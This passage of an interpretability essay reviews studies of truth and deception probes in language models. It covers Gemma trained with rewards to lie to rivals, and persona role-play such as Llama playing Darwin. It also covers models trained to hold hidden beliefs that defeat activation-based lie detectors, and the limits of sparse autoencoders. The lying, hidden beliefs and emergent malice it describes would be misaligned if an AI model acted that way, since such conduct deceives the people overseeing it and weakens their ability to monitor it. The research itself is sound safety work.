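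*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies probes for detecting deception, but its experiments show how a probe can come to measure the answer the task requires instead of the truth. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and misreport to a rival. In ally conversations the required answer is always the true one, so a probe trained only on them can't learn to distinguish the two. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In the last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations then ranked rival conversations almost perfectly backwards. Given one where the number was 1 and one where it was 0, it ranked them correctly in about 0.6 per cent of cases. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked such pairs correctly every time, so the activations still contained information about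 the true number.

The number was in the prompt, so the second probe may only have been reading a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore also tried a task where the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation again recovered the number, but only in deeper layers, and the models in this version did not lie reliably.

The sturdier probe of Lampinen and colleagues was also trained on examples in which the true answer isn't the fitting one. It can't have computed truth as a weighted sum of "this answer fits" and "it is opposite day", just as no weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is gives the disc's colour. So it must have used something else, but that might have been the answer the speaker would give on an ordinary day, which the model presumably has to work out before it can reverse it. That answer can be false, as it is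 when the speaker is a chakra enthusiast answering a question about chakras.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives some support to the explanation that the direction changed its content. It reports that different instructions in the prompt lead to different truth directions. A probe could separate true from false under every prompt tested, but in most layers its direction had little in common with the one found without a prompt. The direction changed even when the prompt didn't ask the model to assess truth, though by less. The chakra conversation may likewise have moved the code for truth to another direction, leaving the old one to mark something else.

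But two different directions can separate the same statements equally well, so a new best direction doesn't show that the old one has stopped working. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a system prompt on one Llama model. When he trained a new probe for each version, the proportion of pairs ranked correctly ranged from 8 to 100 per cent. When he used one probe for all of them, it was never below 87.5 per cent, so most of the apparent change had come from replacing the probe. Lampinen and colleagues kept the same probe throughout each conversation, so the reversals they found need a different explanation.

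They could train another probe at the end of the chakra conversation, on generic and chakra questions together, to check whether the direction representing truth had changed. If one direction separated true from false on both kinds of question, the model would still be representing the facts in a form a simple probe can read. Jayabahu found something similar when he switched to the task in which the model had to infer the number. A probe trained on the original task ranked only 28 per cent of pairs correctly in one model, while probes trained on the new task reached 100 per cent.

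### Playing Darwin

A different experiment suggests that models can play a persona without representing the persona's beliefs as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false claims the person would have believed, such as that a substance called the ether carries light waves, with false claims the person would have rejected. A probe for truth should score both kinds alike, while a probe for the persona's beliefs should group the first kind with true claims.

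The result was much closer to what we would expect from a probe for truth. When a system prompt told the model to play a particular person, it identified itself as that person every time, but the claims he believed scored only slightly higher than those he would have rejected. Even training the model on 300 answers in character moved the scores by just 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. A probe trained to separate the claims the persona believed from those he would have rejected used a direction almost exactly at right angles to the direction for truth. The model may therefore represent what is true separately from what Darwin believed.

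Sturgeon and colleagues also tested behaviour by having the model assert one of the persona's false beliefs, then telling it that many experts disagreed and asking whether it was sure. After the training on 300 answers, the model maintained the claim only 14 per cent of the time, and it often backed down while still speaking as the character. A more intensive kind of character training raised this to 62 per cent and moved the probe's score by 0.12. The score moved most, by 0.28, for false claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators, in a model that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. That model maintained its false claims 56 per cent of the time. The probe's score and the rate of maintaining claims tend to rise together, but they don't rank the models in the same order.

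These findings are hard to reconcile with the chakra conversation. One reason for the difference may be that a model told to play Darwin is openly pretending, as it is when it writes a story, and Lampinen and colleagues also found little change after stories. The model that appears to have talked itself into believing in chakras was never told to pretend. But this doesn't explain why the argument between two copies of a model, which was also a role-play, reversed the readings at every turn. The studies also used different models, and Sturgeon and colleagues scored short statements while Lampinen and colleagues scored answers to questions. Somebody would have to run both sets of personas on one model to find out which difference matters.

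The comparison would also have to ensure that the probe isn't just detecting the persona. In some datasets, every false answer follows a prompt that sets up a dishonest or misinformed character, and every true answer follows an ordinary prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a way to prevent this by putting true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

Better probes may not settle this question soon. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, which he confirmed from their written reasoning and their behaviour on other tasks. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had worked when a prompt told a model to lie, but they did much worse on these models. A detector that used the written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up there. He concludes that current lie detectors can't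 support confident claims about what models believe.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a model's degree of belief from its outputs instead of using probes, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that very capable models are usefully described as having beliefs. Their method avoids the problem of a direction whose content changes with the conversation. But if a model answers every question as a sincere healer would, we can't tell from its answers alone whether the belief in crystals is the model's or only the healer's.

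### Dictionaries with fixed entries

The same problem affects *sparse autoencoders*, which researchers use to find concepts without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. Chalmers recounts that one direction in a version of Claude responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and that Claude talked about the bridge obsessively when researchers amplified that direction. The direction also responded to other bridges, so its label was not exact even in ordinary use.

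A label is useful only if the direction keeps the same meaning. Lampinen and colleagues did not test autoencoders, but they argue that their results make this assumption unsafe. They cite *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which identifies a related assumption in how autoencoders learn. Autoencoders are trained as if the concepts active at one word were independent of those active at earlier words, and as if about the same number were active throughout a text. But in the models Lubana and colleagues examined, the activations became more complex as a text went on, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variation at a given point.

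Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to ordinary autoencoders, splits each activation into a part predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new. In tests on sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, the predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary autoencoders grouped them according to the misleading one.

Temporal Feature Analysis addresses the assumption of independence, but it still builds both parts from one fixed set of directions and does not change their labels. If the direction labelled "factual" comes to mark what a chakra enthusiast believes, the method will track that direction's activity over the conversation more accurately, but the label will still be wrong.

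### Which conversations count?

To turn activations into a log of thoughts, Chalmers needs a theory of content, an account of when a state represents one thing and not another. He finds that in most existing theories, what a state represents depends on the information it carries under the relevant circumstances or on how the system uses it. These principles are much like Harding's first two conditions. He notes that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like democracy, while theories based on use leave many cases undecided. He adds that philosophers increasingly combine the two.

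The chakra conversation creates a difficulty for both principles. The probe's direction correlates with truth when there is no conversation before the question, but with falsehood when a chakra question follows the chakra conversation. So whether the direction carries information about truth depends on which conversations are "relevant". A theory that appeals to a system's history could count the conversations the model was trained on as the relevant ones, but that training may well have included both encyclopedias and the sayings of mystics. The use principle faces a similar difficulty if pushing the activations in one direction favours "yes" at one point and "no" at another, as it did in the steering experiment.

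A theory could avoid the difficulty by assigning content to larger states. The same direction might contribute to one content alongside the activations for a science lesson and to another alongside those for a mystic, just as "theirs" stands for black or white depending on whose turn it is. Anyone logging activations would then need to know how the parts combine before interpreting any of them, and nobody has worked this out for a model the size of Gemma.

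Chalmers expects some log entries to be unstable. He suggests that when a model's answer depends on the prompt, the model makes different judgements at different times and has no settled belief, much as people can be in between believing something and not believing it. On that view, Gemma has a fairly stable belief that sound can't travel through a vacuum, since it answered 95 per cent of the general questions correctly even after the chakra conversation. Its judgements about chakras hold only for a particular conversation, so a log would have to record the conversation along with them.
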